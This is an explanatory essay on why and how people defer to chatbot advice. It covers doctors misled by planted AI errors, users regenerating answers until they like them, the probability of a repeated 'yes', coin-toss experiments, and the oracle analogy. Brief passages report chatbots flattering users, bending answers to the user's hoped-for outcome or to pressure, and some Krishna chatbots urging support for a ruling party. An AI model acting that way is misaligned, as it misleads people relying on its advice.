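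### Doctors follow wrong advice too

Medical training gives doctors a better chance of spotting a bad answer, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

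About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given recommendations that contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Deference probably explains much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it. The comparison group had correct recommendations for all six patients, while a doctor in the other group who spotted every planted error would still have had useful help with only three. A third group working without AI would have shown how much worse doctors did with the wrong advice than on their own.

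In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 exam-style questions each without advice. Each doctor then saw the answer of an AI tool running on Llama 4 Scout, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

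The doctors gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the tool was wrong. They rejected the tool's advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the tool was right. By this count, they lost more correct answers by trusting the tool too little than by trusting it too much. The two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful in practice, and doctors might be more careful with real patients than with exam questions.

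Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported the tool's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to believe the tool may have read them more generously. Even so, the doctors who thought a source supported the wrong answer were not strictly deferring to the tool, because they had looked at the evidence and misjudged it.

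### When seeing a doctor is not an option

Whether someone relies too much on a chatbot also depends on their alternatives. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who had asked AI about health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, a reason given by 38% of users under 30. A survey by West Health and Gallup in late 2025, reported in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), found that 14% of recent users had been unable to pay for a visit and 27% had not wanted to pay for one. PBS quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and doesn't have time to see a doctor about something that seems minor.

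More than half of the people in the same survey who used AI for health said they used it to supplement their care, before or after a doctor's visit (West Health, 2026). A patient who asks a chatbot to explain a lab result and then discusses it with a doctor has a chance to catch mistakes in the explanation.

For someone who can't see a doctor, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. The best evidence on that choice is Bean and colleagues' experiment, which gives no reason to prefer chatbots. Over-triage also harms these people more. If a chatbot tells an uninsured person with a cold to see a doctor, they may pay for a visit they didn't need, or learn to ignore such advice even when it is right.

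The experiment used models from 2024, though, and people didn't get all the help that even those models could give. Given the full descriptions, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time, while participants across all four groups did so 43.0% of the time. Someone who could describe their symptoms completely might therefore have done better by following GPT-4o than by using their own judgement.

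Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit. That may depend on how well the models get missing information from users. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests, 37% of the free replies asked the patient at least one question. The rate ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. A person with a sudden, terrible headache might get the right advice from any of these models if it asked how the headache began.

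## What happens when people ask again until they like the answer?

Asking a chatbot the same question again to get another answer, called regeneration, takes a few seconds and usually costs nothing. Regeneration shopping means repeating or rewording a question until a wanted answer appears, then relying on that answer. Someone who hopes to quit their job but gets a reply in favour of staying can keep asking until a reply favours leaving. That reply may be as well argued as if it had come first, but it is weaker evidence that leaving is a good idea.

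### Asking for comfort and asking as a test

Ling and colleagues found that some users of AI fortune-telling openly ask again until they like the answer. They interviewed 22 Chinese users, aged 18 to 52, and collected 1,842 posts and comments from RedNote, WeChat and a fortune-telling app called Cece over three weeks in March 2025. A 52-year-old business owner said that when a reading doesn't satisfy him, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it". A woman who uses Cece for tarot said she might recalculate if a reading seemed slightly off. Another sometimes repeated a question until the answer felt right or believable. Some users changed the wording a little each time.

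Ling and colleagues conclude that people who ask again until they like the answer want emotional relief, not objective truth. That fits the business owner, but the woman who wanted a believable answer is harder to classify. She has a good reason to reject a reading that describes an only child as the eldest of three, but no such reason to reject one that forecasts a bad year. Both could feel wrong to her, and she might not be able to tell whether she asked again because a reading was inaccurate or because it was unwelcome.

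Another participant went back to the AI after making a decision, to "reconfirm decisions whenever doubt arises". This probably does little harm when the decision is final. But if someone has accepted a new job and not yet resigned from the old one, the doubt may be worth considering, and a reassuring answer could lead them to dismiss it.

The interviews show that some people regenerate answers until they get one they like, but not how common this is. Ling and colleagues don't say how many of the 22 interviewees did it. Only six used these tools at least once a week, and the researchers generally had no old conversations to check people's accounts against.

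Other people repeat a question to find out whether they can rely on the answer, as many of the DeepSeek users in Li and colleagues' study did. In Lin and colleagues' collection, 30% of the general discussion posts about AI fortune-telling compared models, for example debating whether Gemini or GPT predicted better. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who suspected the chatbot of flattering them and reworded their questions to hide which answer they preferred. One user recommended asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, "because GPT can't predict what you want to hear".

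People who ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly are testing it if they count the unwelcome answers, and shopping for an answer if they discard them. Testing can easily turn into shopping. Suppose someone hoping for a "yes" accepts it if it comes first, but responds to a first "no" by asking again, just to check. Each check is sensible on its own, but because the person checks only unwelcome answers, they will end up with "yes" more often than the chatbot's answers justify.

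### What chat logs reveal about repeated questions

No published study seems to have used chat logs to measure how often people regenerate answers about a decision. The closest measurements come from other tasks.

*Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examined about 100,000 requests to an AI tool that edits code. In roughly 7% of them, the programmer repeated the previous prompt word for word within ten minutes and for almost the same place in the code. In rare cases, someone repeated a prompt up to 13 times. Asking again until the code works is a good method, because a programmer can run each new version to check it. A person who asks whether to end a relationship has no such test and may stop at the answer that feels best.

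In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) traced how people in the WildChat collection revised their requests for stories. They linked similar prompts into 24,291 trees, each starting from one prompt and branching as the user changed the plot, characters or wording. When they could identify the earlier prompt behind a revision, it was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. This figure leaves out requests to change a story the chatbot had just written, such as "make it about a cat". Asking for another story misleads nobody, but if people repeat questions about decisions in the same way, a researcher who looked for repeats only within single conversations would miss most of them.

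Two smaller studies recorded how people followed up on answers. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 69.2% of conversations about planning and advice contained at least one follow-up message. A follow-up can add a fact or ask for more detail, so this figure doesn't measure how often people regenerated answers. Some follow-ups probably reflected dissatisfaction, since across all tasks participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-ups and 12.0% of those without.

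*WaLLM* (2025) studied 96 users of a WhatsApp chatbot, most of whom began with factual questions. About 9% of the chatbot's responses were unacceptable. After nearly two-thirds of these, users did not correct the chatbot, rephrase the question or regenerate the response, which the researchers counted as signs of doubt. For factual questions, people may go wrong more often by not asking again than by asking too many times.

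A chatbot's design can also hide how many tries an answer took. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, ZhurinovBeket complained that generating new answers made the earlier ones disappear. Someone replied that the "Try again" button now replaces the previous answer instead of keeping several versions. The exchange is undated and the reply may not be official. If it is right, a user who presses the button four times is left with only the last of five answers.

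### How much a "yes" is worth after several tries

Suppose that a chatbot answers a question with either "yes" or "no", and that "yes" has the same probability *p* on every try. The chance of getting at least one "yes" in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the probability *p* of a "yes" is 0.3, the chance of five "no" answers in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the chance of at least one "yes" is about 0.83. A user willing to ask up to five times will usually get a "yes" from a model that clearly leans towards "no".

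Whether that "yes" should change the user's mind depends on how much more often the chatbot says "yes" to good options than to bad ones. Suppose it says "yes" with probability 0.7 when an option is good and 0.3 when it is bad. Take 200 people, 100 considering a good option and 100 considering a bad one, so that the odds are even before anyone asks. If each person asks once, 70 people with a good option and 30 with a bad one get a "yes". A person who gets a "yes" should put the probability that the option is good at 70 / (70 + 30), or 0.70.

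Now suppose that everyone asks up to five times and stops at the first "yes". The table shows when the "yes" arrives.

| Try on which the first "yes" appears | People with a good option | People with a bad option | Probability that the option is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0 | 30.0 | 0.70 |
| Second | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.50 |
| Third | 6.3 | 14.7 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 1.9 | 10.3 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.07 |
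| Any of the five | 99.8 | 83.2 | 0.55 |

Almost everyone with a good option gets a "yes" within five tries, but so do 83 of the 100 people with a bad one. Someone who knows only that a "yes" appeared at some point should put the probability that the option is good at only 0.55.

People who remember all their tries have more evidence. The sequence "no, no, yes" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if the option is good and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if it is bad. The probability that the option is good is therefore 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.147), or 0.30. The "yes" cancels one "no", and the other "no" still counts against the option. If a person stops at the first "yes", the full record favours the option only if that "yes" came on the first try.

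The same reply can thus justify different conclusions. If the user sends a friend a screenshot of the third answer, the friend may reasonably assume it was the first and arrive at 0.70, while the user, who saw the two refusals, should arrive at 0.30.

### When the answers are not independent

All these figures assume independent draws, meaning that for a good option, each reply has the same chance of being "yes" whatever the earlier replies were, and likewise for a bad option. Asking a real chatbot repeatedly can break this assumption in several ways.

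Some models, such as GPT-4.1 in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, are so consistent that simply repeating a question rarely changes the answer. If a "yes" has a 2% chance, five tries will produce one only about 10% of the time. Repetition therefore works best when the model's answers are almost evenly split. In those cases the first answer was also a weak guide to which way the model leans, so the user loses less by ignoring it.

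A user can get a different answer from a consistent model by changing the question. Suppose each rewording makes "yes" ten percentage points more likely, so that its chance rises from 30% on the first try to 70% on the fifth. The chance of at least one "yes" in five tries is then 97%, compared with 83% if the chance had stayed at 30% on every try. If the user added relevant facts along the way, the later answers are better founded than the earlier ones. But if only the tone changed, from "Should I quit?" to "I've finally found the courage to quit, haven't I?", a late "yes" mainly reflects the wording.

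Asking again in the same conversation causes a different problem. The model receives its own earlier answer along with any complaint from the user, and Cahyono and Subramanian found that some models change their answer under pressure even when given no new facts. Agesipolis did something similar when he told Delphi what Olympia had already answered. Starting a new conversation avoids this problem unless the chatbot has stored notes about the user. A regenerate button may avoid it too. One user in *Is 'regenerate response' a clean slate*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that regenerated replies seemed to start afresh, with only the earlier messages as context. This is one user's observation and may not hold for other chatbots or later versions.

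### When a majority of answers helps

A person who wants to learn something from repeated answers can choose the number of tries beforehand and count every reply. If each reply is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of five is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

The chance that most of five replies are right is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five are right. If each reply is right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right about 98% of the time.

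In the example of the good and bad options, a majority of "yes" answers would raise the probability that the option is good from 0.50 to 0.84. A person who stops at the first "yes" may ask just as many times, but that "yes" would raise the probability only to 0.55. Under a rule against asking again, like the one in the *Yijing*, a "yes" would raise it to 0.70. The rule stops people from asking until they like the answer, but it also stops them from taking a majority vote, which would be more informative than a single answer.

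The same formula shows how repetition can do harm. If each reply is right only 30% of the time, the majority answer among five replies is right 16% of the time, and among 25 replies about 2% of the time. The user will see most of the replies agree and may become more confident, although a single reply would have been more likely to be right than the majority.

"Right 70% of the time" can also mean that a chatbot gets the same 70 questions out of 100 right every time and the other 30 wrong every time. The majority of five replies, or of five thousand, would then still be right on only 70 questions. Taking a majority reduces errors that vary from one reply to the next, but it can't remove a bias that all the replies share, whether from the model's training or from something the user left out. If the user hasn't mentioned that the new employer is close to bankruptcy, none of the replies will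 take it into account.

Most of a chatbot's answers to the same question can be wrong. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) includes a puzzle in which Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is which of them has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 replies printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, and some of them contradict themselves a sentence later. Newer models are much better at such puzzles. A reader can work out that Keira is the wrong answer, which is rarely possible when the question is whether to change careers.

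### Coins and dice

Experiments on coins and dice suggest why an answer that comes only after repeated tries can still feel legitimate. In 1997 the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues had 20 people divide two tasks between themselves and another participant, who was in fact fictional. One task had attractive consequences and the other had neutral ones. Participants could flip a coin to decide, and ten did. Nine of the ten who didn't flip gave themselves the better task, and so did nine of the ten who flipped. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%.

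Perhaps some people decided which side of the coin meant what only after the flip, in their own favour. *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999) removed this excuse by labelling the coin clearly, and the results were still unfair. Making people more self-aware made the results fair, but only if they had moral standards in mind before they acted. Otherwise, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit what they had done. If chatbot users behave similarly, asking for a plain "yes" or "no" won't stop them from disregarding the answer.

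The coin also seems to have made people feel better about their choice. Those who gave themselves the better task after flipping rated their action as more moral. Some had won the toss honestly, and their clear consciences might have explained the higher ratings. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this explanation in a second paper, *Moral hypocrisy*, and found no support for it.

Later experiments by other researchers suggest that people hope to win the coin toss honestly and look for a justification for ignoring it only after they lose. Similarly, a chatbot user might sincerely intend to accept the first answer and find reasons for a second try only when the first answer is "no".

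Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011), in *Justified ethicality*, studied a closer parallel to regeneration. Participants privately rolled a die under a cup and earned money according to the number they reported. Some rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was legitimate, but only the first roll was meant to count. Their reports looked like the highest of three rolls. A fair die shows a six on the first roll 17% of the time, but shows at least one six in three rolls 42% of the time. Participants who could see only one roll lied less. The researchers inferred the lying from the pattern of reports, so they couldn't tell which individuals had lied.

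They also found that people judged a lie less harshly when the reported number had appeared on a roll that didn't count. Reporting a six after seeing a six seems less like making something up. Bassarak and colleagues (2017) point out that participants had both rolled the extra numbers and seen them, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rolling or the seeing provided the excuse. People who regenerate a chatbot's answer also both request the extra answers and see them.

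None of these experiments used a chatbot, and the comparison has limits. The participants knew which outcome was supposed to count, and they gained money or a better task by ignoring it. Most chatbot users haven't promised to accept the first answer, so they break no rule by preferring the third, and they may deceive only themselves. But unlike a die roll, which contains no information, a chatbot's discarded "no" may have been good advice.

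### How people react when they see the answers disagree

People who regenerate answers usually read them one at a time, but researchers have tested what happens when people see several side by side. In the experiment, 252 people in the US and UK each guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers had edited the passages to be alike in other ways.

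Participants who saw contradictory passages rated the AI less capable than those whose passages agreed. The two groups scored about the same on questions about the text, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, those who saw contradictions scored better. This benefit appeared when people read two passages but not when they read three. The researchers suspect that people with three passages skimmed them and went with the majority. One explained, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

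Participants' changes of mind are more revealing than their ratings. Among those who saw one passage, or passages that all agreed, 57 had first guessed a different country from the one the AI named. Of these, 54 switched to the AI's answer, including 18 of the 19 whose first guess was right. When three passages split two to one, 38 of the 54 people who had disagreed with the majority switched to it. Seeing the disagreement made people more willing to keep their own answer, but 11 of the 16 who started with the right answer and saw a wrong majority still gave up their answer.

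These people had little at stake and mostly didn't know the answer, so following the AI was often sensible. They also had no reason to prefer one country to the other. But a person who wants permission to quit a job might feel free to pick the answer they like when the answers conflict.

Contradictions within a single answer can also make people more careful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary model. People relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the result rests on few examples. Regenerating an answer can remove this warning, because two replies may contradict each other even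 though each is consistent, and someone who reads only the last one won't see the contradiction.

Swoopes and colleagues used a question about personal advice as well as factual ones. They showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers to the same question. The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on people's trust in the model or on how human it seemed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

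In interviews, participants drew conflicting lessons from the answers. One who had read the puzzle about elder brothers said that a single answer would have seemed trustworthy, but that a bunch of different ones meant "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the light bulb, took the differences between answers as a sign of wide knowledge. A third, who had repeatedly been told that Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that after getting the same main answer every time they "wouldn't even check Google". That answer is correct, but the participants who kept reading about Keira could have reasoned the same way.

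Four participants had the advice question, which asked how a senior engineer could best balance work and life. One noticed that the answers conflicted, with some recommending strict working hours and others more flexibility. Another said that seeing more answers increased their trust, since "I can always find some information that I really approve of". With ten answers already on the screen, this person could pick one they liked without asking again.

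## Does divination explain why people defer to chatbots?

Chatbots and oracles both answer hard questions through a process that the person asking can't follow, and that person may act on the answer. In *Deus ex machina* (2023), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the law professor Scott Shapiro argue that this likeness helps to explain why people believe chatbots. Their main examples are "godbots", chatbots that answer moral questions in the voice of Jesus or Krishna. But in *Are you there, AI?*, a University of Michigan interview, Keane says that people who pride themselves on their scientific rationality are susceptible too.

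### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People credit an answer when it seems independent of any interested person.
2. Chatbots are opaque, and their answers seem independent of the people who made them.
3. People therefore credit chatbots' answers for the same reason that clients credited oracles.

Boyer's theory of ostensive detachment is that people believe disinterested sources, and Keane says something similar in the interview. He says that when a friend tells you what to do, you can take into account who the friend is and your history together, but an algorithm seems to have a "cool, objective superiority". Keane and Shapiro add that a chatbot seems to know more than any human could and replies as if there were only one answer. They compare this with divination on the Indonesian island of Sumba, which people use for troubling moral and political questions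 without trying to explain how it works.

Keane and Shapiro think that answers from divination and chatbots only seem independent of people. Diviners interpreted the signs, and a chatbot's answers come from human writing and its developers' choices. Some Krishna chatbots had already advised users to support India's ruling party. If they are right, people believe these answers partly because they are mistaken about where the answers come from.

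### Does independence make people believe an answer?

Independence alone can't explain the deference, or people would also believe a coin toss. Keane partly fills this gap by saying that users must also feel that AI surpasses humans. But that feeling may explain most of the deference, because people also follow human experts who have opinions and interests of their own.

If having no stake gave chatbots special authority, people might find advice more persuasive when they think an AI wrote it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with 189 people in the UK and six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. People who read advice to take the selfish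 option gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read advice to be generous. The supposed author made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) similarly found that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice.

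These results count against the idea that an AI label adds authority. They don't refute Boyer's theory, because the philosopher had nothing to gain from the laptop sale either. A better test would attribute the advice to the uncle. If people discounted his advice to keep the promise but followed the same words from a chatbot or a philosopher, the difference would show how much having no stake adds to an adviser's influence.

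### Do chatbots seem independent?

A chatbot's opacity is different from a poison oracle's visible independence. Everyone at the oracle could watch the procedure, and the mystery was why the outcome should be true. Chatbot users can't see how the answer was produced. That may inspire awe, as Keane and Shapiro suppose, but it could also make users wonder what the company wants them to believe.

CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay by anthropologists, suggests that the amount of data behind an algorithm can have the same effect as a throw of the dice, because nobody seems to have chosen the result. This is plausible for a user who imagines a chatbot as the sum of everything people have written, but less so for one who has noticed the chatbot agreeing with them. Most of the users Lin and colleagues interviewed about fortune-telling with chatbots had noticed the chatbot adapting to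 their tone and expectations.

Some of Keane and Shapiro's description is also out of date. They complained in 2023 that chatbots didn't show their sources or offer links, and Keane contrasted this with Google, which at least lists several pages. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find. If people deferred to chatbots mainly because they were opaque, these links should have made people defer less, but no study cited here has compared the same users with and without links.

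### How chatbots differ from oracles

Many diviners used an uncontrolled event that clients could watch, which helped persuade them that nobody had slanted the answer. A chatbot's random draws are hidden, and the user reads only a finished argument. Randomness can't reassure people who don't know about it, and people who see a chatbot give conflicting answers tend to think less of it.

Chatbots' answers also carry information, since a model that answers a question about a rash has learned from a lot of medical writing. This is a serious problem for Keane and Shapiro, because belief in a source that is often right needs no special explanation. Hong and Henrich's view that clients consulted diviners because they thought the method worked fits chatbots better. People may believe chatbots for the same reason, with much better evidence, at least on factual questions.

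Sapiens' *The Age of Digital Divination* applies Hong and Henrich's account to software that predicts such things as illness or whether a defendant will skip bail, rather than to chatbots. Failed predictions go unreported, companies have a reason to play down mistakes, and laypeople can't easily check the results. The essay adds that the possible benefit of a prediction seems large compared with what it takes to get one. If a chatbot is free and answers in ten seconds, even a person who thinks it has a one in fifty chance of helping may ask, so frequent use is weak evidence that people strongly believe its answers.

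Many oracles were ambiguous, and their clients had to work out what they meant. Croesus was told that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia, and he had to decide which empire that was. A chatbot can recommend resigning in March and draft the letter, so the user has less to interpret before acting. A specific answer is also easier to prove wrong. Some oracles did give clear answers, though, as the poison oracle did, and a chatbot can write a horoscope as vague as one in a newspaper.

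Finally, a chatbot may favour the answer the user hopes for, because the wording of a question can hint at it. A bird can't pick up such hints, so in this respect a chatbot is more like Turner's Ndembu diviners, who took their cues from their clients. People may accept the answer because it agrees with them, even if they don't believe in an oracle, although the agreement will count for more if they think the source is impartial.

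### Superstition

If people treat chatbots as oracles, those who believe in astrology might be more willing to believe AI. Lee and colleagues had each participant rate three made-up predictions about investing, supposedly based on astrology, personality psychology and AI. With other traits held constant, each extra point of belief in the astrological prediction went with 0.31 points more belief in the AI one. The figure for the personality prediction was higher, at 0.46.

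The correlation may exaggerate the link. Each participant received either all encouraging or all discouraging predictions from the three sources, and people believed the encouraging ones more. This alone would make the ratings correlated, and the researchers don't list it among the factors they controlled for in this analysis. Some people also give high ratings to everything, which would strengthen the correlation further.

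Another analysis gives better evidence because it did take the type of prediction into account. People who scored 20 points higher on a questionnaire about paranormal beliefs (scored from 15 to 95) rated the AI's prediction about 0.4 points more valid on a seven-point scale. Scoring ten points higher on attitudes to AI (scored from 4 to 40) went with about the same increase. Interest in investing was also linked to the ratings, while a reflective style of thinking made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues call belief in AI a "rational superstition". A simpler reading is that some people more readily believe predictions about themselves, whatever the source. The experiment also measured belief in a made-up prediction that nobody had to act on.

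### Religion

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds and found that religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often. Religious practice (prayer and attending services) correlated with asking AI at 0.31 in the first round and 0.33 in the second. Squaring these figures shows that religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

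Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general, rather than because a chatbot resembles a god or a priest, as the oracle theory suggests. They also turned more often to 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI. In statistical models that tested several explanations together, this general habit accounted for about 71% of the link between being religious and asking chatbots in the first round and 45% in the second. Seeing AI as a moral authority accounted for 21% and 23%. In the second round, a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike and a respect for authority in general explained no significant additional part of the link.

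The smaller effect of AI's perceived authority gives the oracle theory some support. But in the second round, religious practice no longer significantly predicted belief in AI's authority once the researchers controlled for demographic differences. Each survey measured everything at one time, so the results can't show that religion causes people to consult AI. Zheng and colleagues also don't claim that people who ask AI for moral advice follow it.

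Some users speak of AI in religious terms. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) collected 2,051 Reddit posts and comments and compared the chatbot to an oracle, the prompt to prayer and careful prompting to ritual. They found the posts by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so the collection can't show how common such talk is. Their search phrases for prayer and ritual also included "I ask AI for life advice", so they assumed the similarity they set out to study.

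### Other reasons to follow a chatbot

A chatbot that has given someone good answers about tax rules and spreadsheets may seem trustworthy about their marriage too. Landes and colleagues tested this over a brief interaction with 490 people, who first asked an AI adviser their own questions. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the model to give useless advice. It told one person who asked about lazy teammates on a group project that daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants would help. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless adviser −33 and the useful one 38. All of them then read sensible advice on a dilemma such as the laptop sale, and it influenced both groups about equally. But a few minutes of bad answers may not cancel years of good ones from other chatbots, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of long experience.

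People may also defer to chatbots because chatbots argue fluently and confidently. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 people read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five others, then judged whether pushing him was right. The advice came from either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser, with or without an argument. The table gives the share who thought pushing him was right.

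| Adviser | Argument included? | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice made a large difference, but the argument and the adviser did not. Landes and colleagues found much the same in a study of everyday dilemmas with 663 people. A recommendation to be selfish, accompanied only by a restatement of the problem, moved people about 7 points towards selfishness, and adding good reasons did not make it more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points away from selfishness. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

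These experiments show that people don't need an argument to follow advice. Confidence may still have influenced them, because even the bare recommendations were fluent and definite. But people followed a human stranger's unexplained advice about as readily as a machine's, so there is less need for divination as an explanation.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice on a dilemma because it offers an easy escape from an unpleasant choice. Park similarly said that divination let a man move house without having to defend the decision. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its source lower for moral authority but rated the same words as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think these people may have justified their choice afterwards on whatever grounds were available. That fits the escape explanation, but the researchers didn't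 measure whether the dilemma distressed anyone or whether the advice brought relief. Advice also influenced decisions about selling a laptop, which are unlikely to cause much distress.

The effect of warmth seems less simple. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes a study in which trust depended on how well an AI's style suited the seriousness of the situation, as well as on friendliness. Most of Cheng and colleagues' participants gave convenience as a reason for using a chatbot. Convenience explains why people ask, but unless looking elsewhere is too much trouble, it doesn't explain why they accept the answer.

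Several of these explanations could be true at once, and most existing experiments can't separate them. The table lists changes to the advice that could separate them if everything else about it were kept the same.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Whether the adviser stands to gain | People discount an interested person's advice but follow the same advice from a chatbot |
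| Mystery | Whether users learn how the model produces a reply | People follow the advice less once they know |
| Competence | The chatbot's accuracy on factual questions over several weeks | A better record leads people to follow its personal advice more |
| Confidence | Definite or hesitant wording | People follow the definite version more |
| Warmth | A friendly or neutral tone | People follow the friendly version more |
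| Convenience | How easily people can reach another adviser | People follow the chatbot less when a friend is just as easy to ask |
| Relief from responsibility | Whether people must justify their choice to others | People follow the advice more when they will have to answer for it |

Showing people contradictory replies would not be a fair test of mystery, because contradictions are also evidence that an answer is unreliable. The test for independence matters most to Keane and Shapiro's argument. Until someone runs it, divination explains what people want from a chatbot (a final answer to a question they can't settle themselves) better than it explains why they accept the answer they get.

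### What an openly random device does to a decision

A coin has no knowledge, warmth or arguments, and everybody knows how it works. If people still act on a coin toss, they can defer to a source without being mistaken about what it is. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a simulated coin, with one side usually standing for a change and the other for carrying on as before. The study used 22,511 tosses, of which 2,186 were about whether to quit a job.

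Two months later, about 63% of the people who replied had done what the coin indicated, compared with the 50% expected if the coin had no effect. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, the figure was 56%. Assuming equal numbers of heads and tails, people whose coin indicated an important change were therefore about 12 percentage points more likely to make it than people whose coin didn't.

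These people had sought out a coin toss, and the site encouraged them to follow the result for at least two months. Many participants never answered the follow-up surveys, and those who had obeyed the coin may have been more willing to reply. Levitt considers the measured effect on decisions an upper limit. Even so, the coin seems to have influenced some serious decisions without anyone believing that it knew the answer.

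On important questions, people whose coin favoured a change were also happier six months later. The published version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), adds that they were more satisfied with their decisions. Levitt infers that people may be too cautious about major changes. The coin flip carried no information about their jobs or partners, so any benefit must have come from getting more of them to act. A chatbot could help a hesitant person in the same way, and the person's later happiness would then be poor evidence that the chatbot had understood the situation.

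A coin toss can also influence a decision without settling it. In a survey reported in *Catalyzing decisions* (Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder, 2019), 87% of participants had used a coin toss to make a decision. More than half said the toss had stirred up a feeling, such as tension, or happiness or sadness at the result. In an experiment, people who used a random aid reported a stronger sense of suddenly knowing what they wanted than people who didn't. Jaffé and colleagues suggest that people imagine getting the option selected by the toss, and that this strengthens their feelings about it.

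The same could happen with a chatbot. Someone who reads "stay in your job" and feels disappointed may realise that they want to leave. They have used the answer without deferring to it, and a researcher who counted only how often people followed advice would miss this effect. Zeitlyn makes a similar point about divination in a comment on CASTAC's essay, saying that advice can clarify what people want even if they don't follow it. But a chatbot, unlike a coin, also gives reasons, and the person might stop feeling disappointed after reading three paragraphs in favour of staying.

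People can decide what they want before they have enough information. In related experiments summarized by the University of Basel, people who saw a coin toss were less likely to ask for more information before deciding, for example, which medical charity should receive money. They didn't necessarily follow the coin, and they kept their first choice at least as often as people who saw no toss. If chatbots have the same effect, a person could reject a chatbot's advice and still be worse off for having asked, because they stopped looking for information sooner.

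Tossing a coin may relieve people of some blame if they follow it, but it can bring them more blame if they don't. In *Responsibility and accountability for decisions when flipping a coin* (Douneva, Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2019), participants held a person more responsible for doing the opposite of what the coin indicated than for following it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people also hold someone more responsible for rejecting a chatbot's advice than for following it.

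### When is deference warranted?

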